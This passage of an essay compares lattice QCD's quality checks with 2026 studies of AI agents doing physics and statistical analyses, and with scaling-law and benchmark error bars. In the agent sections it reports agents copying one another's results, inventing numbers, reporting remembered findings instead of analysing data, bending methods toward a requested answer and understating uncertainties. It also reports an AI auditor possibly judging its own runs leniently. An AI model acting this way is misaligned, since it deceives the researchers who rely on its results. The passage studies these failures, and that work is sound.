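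To catch such cases, the group has adopted a test that Luigi Del Debbio and Alberto Ramos, both now members of FLAG, proposed in 2021. The test is to change the energy at which the series is evaluated by a factor of two and see how much α_s shifts. With an infinite series α_s would stay the same, so any shift comes from the missing terms. The shift is 0.1 to 0.2 percent for step scaling at 80 GeV. For the small loops it is around 3 percent, while FLAG's error is only 1.1 percent. In its 2024 review, FLAG concedes that this error now looks optimistic and may have to change, whereas Del Debbio and colleagues describe the test results as in line with the quoted ranges.

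The test can also underestimate the error. The ALPHA collaboration tried it on a family of couplings whose correct behaviour it knew from step scaling. For some of them, doubling and halving the energy gave an error estimate much too small to explain an 8 percent discrepancy in Λ.

### Are the thresholds too loose?

Some of the most direct criticism of FLAG's criteria comes from its own members. In the chapter on the strong coupling, they say that the limits for a circle aren't very strict. They kept these limits because few existing calculations would pass stricter ones. Del Debbio and colleagues, who make up the whole working group, think the structure of the criteria is still adequate but the numerical limits "should be tightened eventually".

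A circle therefore depends partly on what the field can currently do. If FLAG based its limits only on the accuracy users need, it might have no average for some quantities, and physicists would probably pick a single result themselves. A loose standard with a published explanation seems better than that, provided users don't take a circle as a guarantee.

The general continuum rule has a similar weakness. It gives a star for three suitably spread grids, two of them finer than 0.1 fm. Aoki and colleagues call one study of ratios of scale-setting lengths worrying because the expected *a*² behaviour seemed to begin only below about 0.05 fm. If that is typical of these quantities, many calculations with a star have no data in the region where their extrapolation formula holds. One threshold for all quantities can't allow for this, which is a good argument for tests like δ that use each calculation's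 own data.

A more basic objection is that a symbol makes a complicated calculation look simple. FLAG has acknowledged this since its early editions, and calls its criteria subjective and evolving. It replies that people outside the field will use lattice results anyway, and that without ratings they would do so with no assessment of quality. This is a convincing defence of having ratings, but it doesn't address the problem that the averages compare only final numbers, which is why Tsang wants groups to publish intermediate results as well. When two final values disagree, FLAG can widen the error, but finding out which step went wrong usually takes a new calculation.

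## How AI agents do under similar checks

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can read files, write and run programs, look at the output and try again. In 2026 several groups tested agents on scientific analyses, using checks much like those of lattice QCD. Some groups compared an agent's result with an answer they already knew or had hidden from it. Others gave many agents the same data and measured how much the results differed.

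### Agent-written lattice code

To measure a correlation function, someone has to work out every way the quarks created at one time can connect to those removed later, and write a program that adds up the contributions with the right signs. A program with a wrong index or sign often runs normally but calculates the wrong quantity.

*LQCDMASTER* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents that writes these programs from a request in ordinary language. One agent drafts a plan, a second criticises it, and a physicist can revise it before any code is written. The system then writes the code using instructions from lattice experts. A conventional program generates the list of quark connections, because a language model could easily make mistakes in it.

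The group gave the system 70 tasks on one ensemble and compared every output with that of experts' hand-written code. Outputs counted as matching if they agreed to within about 10⁻¹². With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the language model, 63 outputs matched. Three more differed only by an overall sign, which is a matter of convention. The remaining four were real failures that ran without an error message and passed the automatic checks, so only the comparison with the experts' code revealed them.

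The group then repeated the test with a different language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and changed nothing else. In the table, a two-point function is the basic correlation function described earlier, and a three-point function adds an interaction between the particle's creation and removal.

| Type of calculation | Tasks | Matches with GPT-5.4 | Matches with DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-point functions, quarks at one point | 20 | 20 | 16 |
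| Two-point functions, quarks apart | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Loops of gluon field | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Three-point functions of mesons | 13 | 13 | 7 |
| Three-point functions of baryons | 15 | 10 | 13 |
| Total | 70 | 63 | 56 |

All four of GPT-5.4's failures were in three-point functions of baryons, the hardest class. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better there but often assigned the wrong quark flavours in mesons. The expert instructions and the conventional program seem to matter a lot. Claude Code, a general coding agent, had the software's documentation but neither of these aids, and it didn't produce a working program for any of the 20 simplest tasks.

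The system took 3.5 to 11 minutes per quantity, compared with one to eight hours for an expert. However, a comparison to twelve digits is possible only where trusted code already exists, which is where a new program is least needed. The group also used the system for a quantity that nobody had calculated before, a property of mesons measured along a diagonal path through the grid. It checked this result against a second, independently written program, and the two agreed within statistical errors, which is a much looser test than agreement to twelve digits. The benchmark also stops at the correlation function, so it leaves out fit ranges, continuum extrapolations and error budgets, where most disagreements between lattice groups arise.

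### Checks that come from theory

Some calculations contain their own checks. In *Agentic AI for QCD perturbation theory*, Lundstrum (2026) used Anthropic's Claude models for the perturbative stage of renormalisation, which converts a lattice result from an RI condition to the standard convention.

Lundstrum divided the work into small pieces of code and checked each separately. For example, one piece rewrites products of quark spin matrices in a standard form. Lundstrum worked out several cases by hand and required the agent's code to reproduce them. The agent could then apply the code to hundreds of diagrams with few mistakes.

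Theory provides further checks on the assembled result. The calculation contains an arbitrary number, the gauge parameter, which must drop out of certain parts of the answer. It also produces infinite terms, and theory determines which of these may appear and some of their coefficients. Lundstrum applied four such checks to the first calculation, and each revealed a problem. Claude made very few algebraic slips, but where the instructions left a choice open, it made its own assumptions, sometimes different ones in different steps. In one place it used the four-dimensional rules for spin matrices, and in another the rules for a variable number of dimensions.

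After Lundstrum fixed these problems, the result was compared with that of a collaborator who had done the calculation without Claude, and the two agreed the first time. In a second, harder calculation, a check on how the answer depends on the charm quark's mass showed that the agent had written this mass in two different notations. A third calculation took only a few hours because a new agent could reuse the files from the first.

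These conditions are close to ideal for an agent because theory rules out most wrong answers. But many of the checks concern the infinite terms, and the conversion factor depends on the finite ones, so the collaborator's independent calculation is the most reassuring evidence for the first result. A continuum extrapolation has far fewer such internal checks, and no symmetry determines whether three noisy points justify an *a*⁴ term.

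### An unblinding protocol for agents

In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026) asked agents to carry out complete analyses of experimental data, including choosing the method and estimating the errors. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and used archived data from ALEPH, an experiment at CERN's former electron–positron collider, and CMS, an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider. A typical request was a few sentences long.

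The framework copies the blinding procedure of large experiments.

1. The agents develop the analysis on simulated data and leave the real signal region alone.
2. After a panel of reviewer agents has approved the work, they run it on a random 10 percent of the real data.
3. The process stops, and a human approves the unblinding, asks for changes or ends the analysis.
4. Only after approval do the agents analyse all the data.

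Moreno and colleagues could compare nine of the resulting numbers with published values. Eight were within two standard deviations. The ninth, the width of the Z boson, was 3.4 standard deviations too low because the agents had not fully corrected for the way event selection varied with energy. The paper points out that some of the agreement means little. The agents' value for the strong coupling was almost 10 percent off, but it still counted as agreeing because its error was about 17 percent.

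The measurement of Higgs bosons decaying to tau leptons shows how hard it is to protect an analysis from bias after unblinding. The result is the measured rate divided by the rate that the Standard Model predicts, so the expected answer is 1. The agent's first fit to the full data gave 0.34 ± 1.20. The agent then found that it had assigned an arbitrary 35 percent uncertainty to the top-quark background, although it had already measured this background in the data. Using the measurement changed the result to 1.20 ± 1.13. The published value is 1.01 ± 0.41.

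The new fit is better than the old one, and the shift is smaller than the error bar. But the agent improved the fit after seeing a low result, and the change moved the result towards the expected value. Nobody can tell whether the agent would have found the same weakness if the first fit had given 1.0. BMW's corrections during peer review raised the same question about human analysts. In another episode the agent programmed a goodness-of-fit test incorrectly, so every fit looked almost perfect, with p-values around 0.99. The agent later replaced the test.

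The blind also didn't hide the expected answer. Language models learn many published results in training, and these agents could consult the literature. The main protection for the data was a standing instruction not to look at them. Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics*, also relied on an instruction when they had an agent reproduce a published simulation study of Higgs decays at a planned collider. They told it not to use the published numbers as targets, and its results came within about 2 percent of all four published values. They had fixed the analysis before the comparison, but they avoid calling the test blinded, and no technical barrier kept the agent from looking up the numbers.

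### Sealed worlds

Testing an agent is safer with data whose true answer appears nowhere in the literature. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (Novák, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this with "sealed worlds", simulated datasets with a true answer that only the testers know. An agent gets one public dataset and up to 7.5 hours to develop an analysis program. The testers then freeze the program and run it, without internet access, on many sealed worlds.

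The worlds differ in their physics and in the simulated detector. In one of the four tasks, the agent must measure the mass of the Higgs boson. The real mass is 125 GeV, but in a sealed world it might be 115 GeV, or there might be no Higgs signal at all. A program that always returns 125 GeV will be wrong in most worlds, and so will one that the agent has tuned to quirks in the public dataset.

#### How the score works

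The score depends on the measured value as well as its quoted uncertainty. If the program reports a value x with uncertainty σ and the truth is t, the pull is z = (x − t)/σ, the distance from the truth in units of the quoted error. For each world the penalty is

ln(σ/σ_ref) + ½(z² − 1)

where σ_ref is the uncertainty of an expert analysis of the same world. The first term penalises imprecision and the second penalises results that are further from the truth than their error bars suggest. For an agent that quotes the same uncertainty as the expert, a pull of 1 costs nothing, a pull of 2 costs 1.5 and a pull of 3 costs 4.

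Suppose an agent's results scatter around the truth by σ_ref. Quoting a smaller error reduces the first term but, on average, increases the second by more.

| Quoted error | First term | Second term, on average | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the real scatter | −0.69 | 1.50 | 0.81 |
| Equal to the real scatter | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Twice the real scatter | 0.69 | −0.38 | 0.32 |

The best strategy is to quote the correct error, and understating it by a factor of two is penalized more than overstating it by the same factor.

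Another term penalizes bias common to all worlds. Suppose every result is too high by one error bar. This can't be detected from a single world, because a fluctuation of that size is normal, but over 40 worlds the random part averages out and the bias remains. The individual worlds contribute an average penalty of 0.5 and the common-bias term adds another 0.5, for a total of 1. The final score is exp(−2 × penalty), so the analysis would score about 14 percent of the expert's result. Because the testers know the true values, they can use sealed worlds to detect the kind of shared shift that a lattice error budget misses.

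Other faults, such as a model that fits the data badly or an omitted source of systematic error, carry smaller penalties. If the uncertainties are accurate and there are no such faults, a score of 50 percent means the analysis is as precise as the expert's would be with half the data.

To test the scoring, Novák and colleagues submitted analyses with deliberate flaws. On the Higgs mass task, a program that reported a memorised mass scored less than 1 percent of the expert's result, and one that skipped detector calibration scored 4 percent. Understating every uncertainty lowered the score to 34 percent. An analysis that overstated them all threefold still scored 88 percent, presumably because the evaluator for this task recalculates the uncertainties from the agent's statistical model instead of using the reported ones.

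#### What the agents scored

Novák and colleagues tested eleven models, with nine sessions per model on each task. Google's Gemini 4 Argon averaged 60 percent of the expert score over the four tasks, compared with 38 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 31 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. Six sessions, all by Gemini 4 Argon, did better than the expert at calibrating particle jets, but no session matched the expert on the other three tasks.

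Scores varied widely between sessions. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted the Higgs mass task three times with the same prompt and settings, and its scores ranged from 8 to 89 percent. A single good run is therefore weak evidence that the next one will be good. Giving the agents an expert's plan for the analysis didn't raise the average score. Low reasoning effort clearly lowered Claude Opus 5.5's scores, but above the medium setting, scores differed more between sessions than between settings.

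The agents' uncertainties are the result most relevant to lattice QCD. They were often as small as the expert's, but the agents' results missed the true answer by more than these uncertainties allowed. The agents understated their errors far more often than they overstated them. On real data, where nobody knows the true answer, many of these analyses would have looked as precise as the expert's. Some would still have been caught, because the poor analyses of the Higgs mass often also failed an ordinary goodness-of-fit test, which doesn't require the true answer.

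Sealed worlds can test only for the effects that their makers include. In the jet calibration, the expert's uncertainties on the energy scale allow for flaws in the simulation of the physics, but the same simulation produced all the sealed worlds, so those flaws never appeared. The best agents' corrections were about as close to the truth as the expert's, and the agents scored higher because their quoted errors were about half as large. With real data, the expert's larger errors might well be the right ones. The Mainz group's trial on invented data had the same limitation, since it covered only the kinds of grid error that the group had put in.

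### 150 agents and one dataset

For most research questions, nobody knows the true answer. Researchers can still give many analysts the same data and question and measure how much their results vary, which is called analyst dispersion. In a well-known study of this kind, 164 teams of finance researchers tested six hypotheses about a stock market, which took the equivalent of 27 years of work.

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) repeated the exercise with 150 Claude agents, which took about 25 hours and cost $1,558. The agents analysed all trades and price quotes from 2015 to 2024 for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Each agent worked in an isolated environment because, in trial runs without isolation, agents had found and copied one another's results.

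The agents disagreed, mostly for reasons that a human expert would accept. When asked how trading volume had changed, agents that measured it in dollars found a rise of 6.1 percent a year, and those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6 percent. This choice accounted for 95 percent of the variance between agents. Both answers can be correct because they answer different versions of the question, much as two lattice groups can get different results because they define isospin-symmetric QCD differently. On another question, the choice between two ways of computing the same statistic changed the sign of the typical result.

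Such differences were often larger than the errors the agents quoted. For four of the six hypotheses, the middle half of the results spanned more than three times the typical agent's standard error.

The agents nevertheless tried fewer approaches than the human teams had. All 150 fitted a trend line by ordinary least squares. None used a method based on relative changes, which 58 percent of the human teams had used, though the wording of the instructions may have steered the agents away from it. The agents' choices also depended heavily on the model. 87 percent of the agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 measured market efficiency with autocorrelations, while every agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 used variance ratios.

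#### Peer review and imitation

After the first round, each agent received a written review from another AI and could revise its work. 42 percent of the agents changed the quantity they measured, but the spread of their answers stayed almost the same.

The agents then saw the five highest-rated reports. Among agents that converged on the same kind of measure, the spread fell by 80 to 99 percent. However, the way they converged suggests they were copying. On the question about trading volume, 87 percent of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68 percent of those that had used shares switched to dollars. If the reports had contained a good argument for one measure, most of the switching should have been in one direction. The five RBC/UKQCD groups also settled on a common method after comparing results, but they could justify it with measurements of the grid errors.

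Agents can also agree because they share a habit. Gao and Xiao ran 35 of OpenAI's Codex agents on the original task. On questions with an unambiguous measure, their typical results were almost the same as the Claude agents'. But 34 of the 35 measured volume in shares, so the middle half of their results for volume covered only 1.7 percentage points, compared with 10.7 for the Claude agents. Someone who ran only the Codex agents would have concluded that the answer hardly depended on the method. The one Codex agent that used dollars found a rise of 5.8 percent a year, close to the Claude agents' figure. A wide spread is therefore good evidence that a result depends on the analyst's choices, but a narrow one may only mean that the analysts think alike.

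### Steering the answer

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) tested whether agents find what the user wants. They ran 4,946 analyses with four older language models on three datasets, which covered red cards in football, programmers using AI, and American voters. For each dataset they specified exactly which quantity to estimate, so agents couldn't disagree just because they answered different questions. The estimates for the voter dataset still ranged from negative to positive.

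The prompts came in five versions. One was neutral, one called the hypothesis plausible and one called it implausible. A fourth told the agent to look for analyses that supported the hypothesis while keeping to accepted practice, and the fifth encouraged it to keep trying until it found support. The share of agents that reported support was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the fifth prompt than with the one that called the hypothesis implausible, depending on the dataset. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference.

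This comes closer than anything in lattice QCD to measuring the bias that blinding is meant to prevent, because only the framing changed, not the data or the question. It suggests that a mild expectation affects these models much less than an instruction to find support. But it doesn't test blinding, because the agents were told whether an effect was likely, whereas a lattice analyst may know the competing values to three digits and can see how close each fit comes to them.

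A separate AI auditor read the full record of each run and rejected a third of them, for example because the agent had invented numbers or estimated the wrong quantity. In pilot runs, some agents had reported published findings from memory without analysing the data. The auditor rejected more than half of the runs in which the agent was told to find support, compared with a little over a fifth of the others. The rejections narrowed the gap between the prompts but did not close it. The auditor could find no mistake in many of the steered analyses, because the agent had chosen acceptable methods that gave the desired answer.

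### Making a list of the choices

A reader can judge such selection only by knowing which choices the analyst made, and written reports leave some of them out. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) examined the code behind 204 of the agents' analyses of the red-card data and 19 by human teams. They used a language model to extract each decision from the code and group the alternatives, and a person reviewed the doubtful cases.

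They found 317 decisions on which the analyses could differ. Only 17 of these came up in at least a quarter of the analyses and also divided them substantially. The accompanying text left out 7 to 9 percent of the choices in the code. Someone working from the reports alone would have recovered about 64 percent of the agents' decisions and 53 percent of the human teams'. The human-written list of categories that Bertran and colleagues had used left a third of the recorded decisions unclassified.

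The 17 main decisions predicted about a quarter of the variation in whether an agent reported support for the hypothesis, and the most influential was how to calculate the standard error. But the 17 decisions predicted only 3 percent of the variation in the estimated size of the effect. So even a careful list of the main choices can leave most of a numerical disagreement unexplained, at least for this dataset and this method of prediction.

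Gao and Xiao's 150 agents had spent most of their effort rediscovering the same few choices, so in a second project the pair had one agent list the possible choices for a published paper and another reject the indefensible ones. A third ran the main combinations, and a fourth checked the third agent's code. This resembles BMW's 432 analyses of the hadron masses, except that agents list the choices. The median cost was $56 per paper.

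They applied the method to ten published studies in management, finance and economics, and reproduced the original estimates in all ten. In two, none of the alternative analyses supported the published conclusion at the usual significance level. This result depends on the agents' judgement of which alternatives are valid, so it does not prove the two conclusions wrong.

AI review was more useful here than it had been for the 150 agents. The reviewing agents found five errors serious enough to invalidate results and around 40 other major problems. One agent, for example, had labelled an invalid procedure as a randomisation test, and its output would have looked plausible. Agents seem better at finding such mistakes in one another's code than at settling which of two acceptable methods to use. As with BMW's histogram, though, the spread reflects only the choices that someone listed.

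### Errors that models share

The spread in agents' results can't reveal a mistake they all make, so it matters how often different models make the same mistake. Researchers have measured this mostly on questions with known answers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a second set, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Some of the agreement probably arises because certain wrong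 options are tempting to people as well as models.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this. They tested 38 newer models on ten benchmarks and used the other models' answers to estimate how attractive each question's wrong answers were. On their scale, 0 means no more shared failure than chance would produce and 1 is the maximum. They also tried to predict which pairs of models would fail together by compressing the two models' texts jointly, since compression saves more space when texts share patterns.

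Shared failure fell from 0.167 among the pairs of models with the most similar texts to 0.086 among those with the least similar. Differences in the meaning of the texts barely predicted shared failure on their own. Choosing dissimilar models therefore seems to help, but even the least similar pairs made the same mistakes more often than they would by chance.

The correlation is higher still for forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between pairs of models. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, but that comes from earlier research on other questions, so the gap may not be exactly this large. Unexpected events also produce some correlation, because they make every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

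Averaging helps little when the correlation is this high. If three models have errors of equal size with a correlation of 0.77, their average has an error only 8 percent smaller than a single model's, and adding more models with the same correlation can bring the reduction to at most 12 percent. For people with a correlation of 0.2, averaging three forecasts reduces the error by 32 percent, and averaging a very large number reduces it by up to 55 percent. The four lattice groups in the earlier example faced the same kind of limit because they shared an ingredient.

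*The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) offers weaker evidence about calculations. It reports correlations of up to 0.65 between models in which everyday calculation problems they get right. Models therefore tend to fail on the same problems, which could be the hard ones, but the correlations don't show whether they arrive at the same wrong number.

Shared errors also weaken AI review. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given that answer itself. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. In Bertran and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 audited runs by four models, including itself. It rejected 18 percent of its own runs and between 26 and 48 percent of the other models' runs. Its own runs may have been better, but the experiment can't rule out that it judged them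 more leniently.

Quiz questions and forecasts are rather different from a long analysis, in which an agent can run tests and correct itself. The closest lattice evidence is the comparison of two language models in LQCDMaster, and it is more encouraging. GPT-5.4 failed on four of the baryon tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on one, so they shared at most one failure. Comparing their outputs would have exposed at least three of GPT-5.4's four failures without any expert code. The numbers are very small, however, and both versions of the system used the same expert instructions and the same program for listing quark connections. A mistake in the instructions or the program could have led both versions to the same wrong answer.

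## Whether automated AI research could use such machinery

The tests of AI agents described so far each covered a single analysis, but lattice QCD's checks also depend on how the whole field works. Lattice groups agree on the quantity they are calculating, have a theory of how most errors shrink, and work separately. They mostly act in good faith, and FLAG has public criteria and years in which to apply them. AI research would need some version of each of these conditions before similar machinery could check its results, whether people or agents produced them.

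Scaling laws are the best test case, because researchers find them much as lattice physicists find a continuum value, by fitting a formula to cheap runs and extrapolating. A language model has N adjustable numbers, called parameters, and learns from D tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its loss measures how badly it predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. The most widely used scaling law is

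L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the loss that remains however large the model and its training data become. Training takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed computing budget has to choose between a larger model and more data. According to the formula, the best N grows as C^a, with a = β/(α + β).

### Two answers for one exponent

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues estimated the exponent a at 0.88, or 0.73 after a correction, and their law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.5. With a thousand times more computing, the recommended model would be 155 times larger under an exponent of 0.73 but only 32 times larger under 0.5. Hoffmann and colleagues used their rule to train a model called Chinchilla, which beat larger models trained with similar amounts of computing. This showed which rule worked better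 in practice, but nobody knew why the two studies disagreed.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, found the causes by reproducing Kaplan's result in their own set-up and then changing the method step by step. They used more than 900 training runs, on models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. On one of their two datasets, the exponent changed as follows.

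| Method | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.835 |
| Also count the computing in the model's last layer | 0.706 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.602 |
| Also lower the learning rate during each run | 0.571 |
| Constant learning rate again, but settings tuned for each model size | 0.497 |

Leaving out the last layer understates the computing by roughly 10 percent for the larger models and 90 percent for the smallest, which tilts the fitted line. The learning rate is the size of the adjustments a model makes as it trains, and the warmup is the period at the start when this rate rises. Kaplan's warmup lasted 1.57 billion tokens, which is about as long as, or longer than, the best total training time for many small models. Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected the way the learning rate falls later in training, but changing that moved the exponent by only 0.03.

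RBC/UKQCD diagnosed the kaon-mixing discrepancy in the same way, by applying both methods to its own data. The sizes of the steps in the table might depend on their order, so they don't show exactly how much of the gap each cause explains.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attributed much of the gap to Kaplan's use of small models and a parameter count that left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws. The most important factor was tuning hyperparameters, the training settings a researcher chooses, such as the learning rate. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, they couldn't fit a reliable law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. These findings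 conflict less than they seem to, because Lourie and colleagues tested how well each law fits and predicts, whereas the 2024 papers were about which exponent it gives.

Poor tuning is especially harmful because it affects small models most. Lourie and colleagues found that 7.9 percent of the settings they tried came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. A researcher who tries only a few settings will therefore make small models look worse than they are, and the curve used for extrapolation will have the wrong slope.

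The 2022 study also had a faulty error bar. One of its three methods fitted the full formula and gave an exponent between 0.454 and 0.455. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) read the data for 240 runs off a published figure and repeated the fit. They obtained 0.513 with a standard error of about 0.02, and calculated that the published precision would have required about 600,000 training runs, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500. One of the original authors confirmed that the program had averaged the fitting error over the runs instead of adding it up, which made the optimiser stop too early, both in the main fit and in the resampling that produced the error bar.

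*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the check and found an interval more than 40 times wider than the published one, centred on about 0.50. At Chinchilla's scale, the original paper's faulty fit gave a recommendation of about 70 training tokens per parameter, while its other two methods gave about 20. Comparing the three results before publication could have exposed the mistake, which the published error bar did not reveal.

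### Extrapolating outward

A continuum extrapolation ends close to the data. In the worked lattice example, the result on the finest grid was 201.34 and the true value was 200, so skipping the extrapolation would have caused an error of only 0.7 percent. Grid errors vanish at zero spacing, and theory predicts which powers of the spacing *a* they follow. Scaling laws, by contrast, are extrapolated to training runs hundreds or thousands of times larger than any in the fit. Theorists have proposed explanations for these laws, but practitioners still get the exponents from the data.

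Suppose x is the amount of computing relative to the largest run in a fit, and two researchers propose

Curve 1: L = 1.800 + 0.500 x^(−0.15)

Curve 2: L = 1.626 + 0.674 x^(−0.12)

| Computing, x | Curve 1 | Curve 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.798 | 2.797 |
| 0.1 | 2.506 | 2.515 |
| 1 | 2.300 | 2.300 |
| 300 | 2.013 | 1.966 |

The curves differ by at most about 0.3 percent in the range of the data, but by 2.3 percent at 300 times the largest run. If Curve 1 is right, reaching the loss that Curve 2 predicts there would take about five times as much computing. Loss falls so slowly at this scale that a modest error in predicting it can mean a large error in the computing needed.

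*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that the effect of an error in an exponent grows with the logarithm of how far the forecast goes beyond the data. If the exponent a has a standard error of 0.018, the error in the recommended model size is about 11 percent for a forecast 300 times beyond the data and 18 percent for one 10,000 times beyond it. The disagreement between exponents of 0.73 and 0.5 changes the recommended size by a factor of 3.7 at the shorter distance. Differences in method matter more than statistical error here, as they do in many lattice calculations.

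Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much curves that fit the same data about equally well can differ in the compute they imply. In a synthetic dataset, they found two curves whose fitting error was within 1 percent of the lowest possible. At 300 times the range of the data, the compute these curves implied for the same loss differed by a factor of 74.6. For four published datasets, they ran the usual fitting procedure and then searched for other curves that fitted at least as well as the result. The compute these curves implied differed by factors of 14 to 146.

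Part of that range comes from poor optimisation. The fitting errors from the usual procedure were 2 to 180 percent above the minimum, so a better search would rule out some of the curves. Mlodozeniec and Frei provide an algorithm that finds a fit guaranteed to be close to the best and bounds the predictions of all fits that are nearly as good. Those bounds give a range of predictions without probabilities, much like the spread of a set of lattice fits.

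Some methods give a wrong answer even when the data have no noise. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, studied one that many AI companies use. The researcher picks a computing budget, trains models of several sizes, each with that budget, and fits a parabola to the loss plotted against the logarithm of model size. The parabola's lowest point gives the recommended size. But the true curve isn't a parabola, and its lowest point differs from the fitted one unless α equals β. For the published Chinchilla formula, the recommendation is off by 4.1 percent when the sizes run from a sixteenth to sixteen times the best one, and by 0.3 percent when they run from half to double. More training runs over the same range don't remove this error, just as more configurations don't remove the error from fitting a straight line to curved lattice data.

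The problem was larger in the data for Meta's Llama 3, where the parabola method recommended about 60 percent more training data than a direct fit of the full formula. Czech and colleagues estimate that following this recommendation would waste 6.5 percent of the computing budget, or $1.4 million. Most of the gap came from budgets where the model sizes were badly centred or the curve was nearly flat. When they removed those budgets, the two methods agreed. Simple data-quality rules, similar in spirit to FLAG's, would have removed most of the disagreement.

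Long extrapolations can also succeed. In 2026 the Marin team, which releases its models and training recipes, published a forecast for a model with 25 billion parameters before training it. The forecast used runs at least 300 times smaller and came within 0.2 percent of the final loss. On Besiroglu and colleagues' curve, an error of that size at the same scale corresponds to a difference of about 11 percent in computing, which is impressive. One of Mlodozeniec and Frei's four datasets appears to come from this project, so a wide range of acceptable fits doesn't mean the chosen one will fail. Still, one success with one carefully designed recipe isn't enough to determine how large the error bar on the next forecast should be.

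AI research has an advantage over lattice QCD here, because a developer with enough money can train the large model and see whether the forecast was right, whereas nobody can simulate at zero lattice spacing. But the main purpose of the forecast is to help decide whether and how to spend that money, and the check comes only after the money is spent.

### Agreeing on the quantity

Lattice groups have a common target because of universality, which means that all valid discretisations should agree at zero spacing. No similar principle requires two kinds of language model to have the same exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues mention a study in which better training data changed the optimal balance between tokens and parameters. Two laboratories can therefore disagree without either having made a mistake, as lattice groups can when they define isospin-symmetric QCD differently.

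Researchers could solve this by agreeing on a dataset, a model design, a way of counting parameters and a test text, and then all estimating the same loss. This would work like the muon window, which isolates one part of a harder calculation. Matching estimates would show that the groups had run and analysed the experiment properly, but not that the result applied to next year's models.

Benchmarks, the sets of test questions or tasks that developers use to compare models, raise the same problem. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Suppose a model always gets the same 160 of 200 questions right and the other 40 wrong. Its accuracy on the benchmark is exactly 80 percent. As an estimate of its accuracy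 on similar questions, that figure has a 95 percent interval of about ±5.5 percentage points, which running the same questions again won't narrow.

### Error bars on evaluations

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) set out ways to calculate and report such uncertainties, which were rarely reported at the time. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from papers published between 2018 and 2024, and only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). The review covered mainly academic work, so it provides little evidence about evaluations inside companies.

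METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published something close to a lattice error budget. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. To do this, it fits a curve to the model's successes and failures on about 230 tasks. In March 2026, it listed the main uncertainties in these estimates for recent models (METR, 2026).

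| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the time horizon |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the set | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| Shape of the fitted curve | Up to 35% lower |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | Usually small, but 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Errors in the estimated task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0 to 60% |

METR's published intervals include only the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. The other effects mostly lower the estimate, so adding their squares to get a symmetric error, as a lattice group would, could be misleading. METR thinks the estimates from other reasonable analysis choices generally fall within the published intervals, but those intervals are very wide. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, according to Understanding AI.

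The top of that interval is an extrapolation, because no task in the set takes more than 30 hours. In May 2026, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An AI evaluator has to keep building harder tasks to maintain its precision. Lattice groups don't have this difficulty, because the proton's mass stays the same while they improve their methods.

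METR also publishes its code, data and corrections. In March it lowered some recent estimates by up to 20 percent after fixing a mistake in its curve fitting. Outsiders can refit the data too. The post *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four models of progress that describe the past equally well but give very different forecasts, a problem that scaling laws share.

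### Agents that choose experiments

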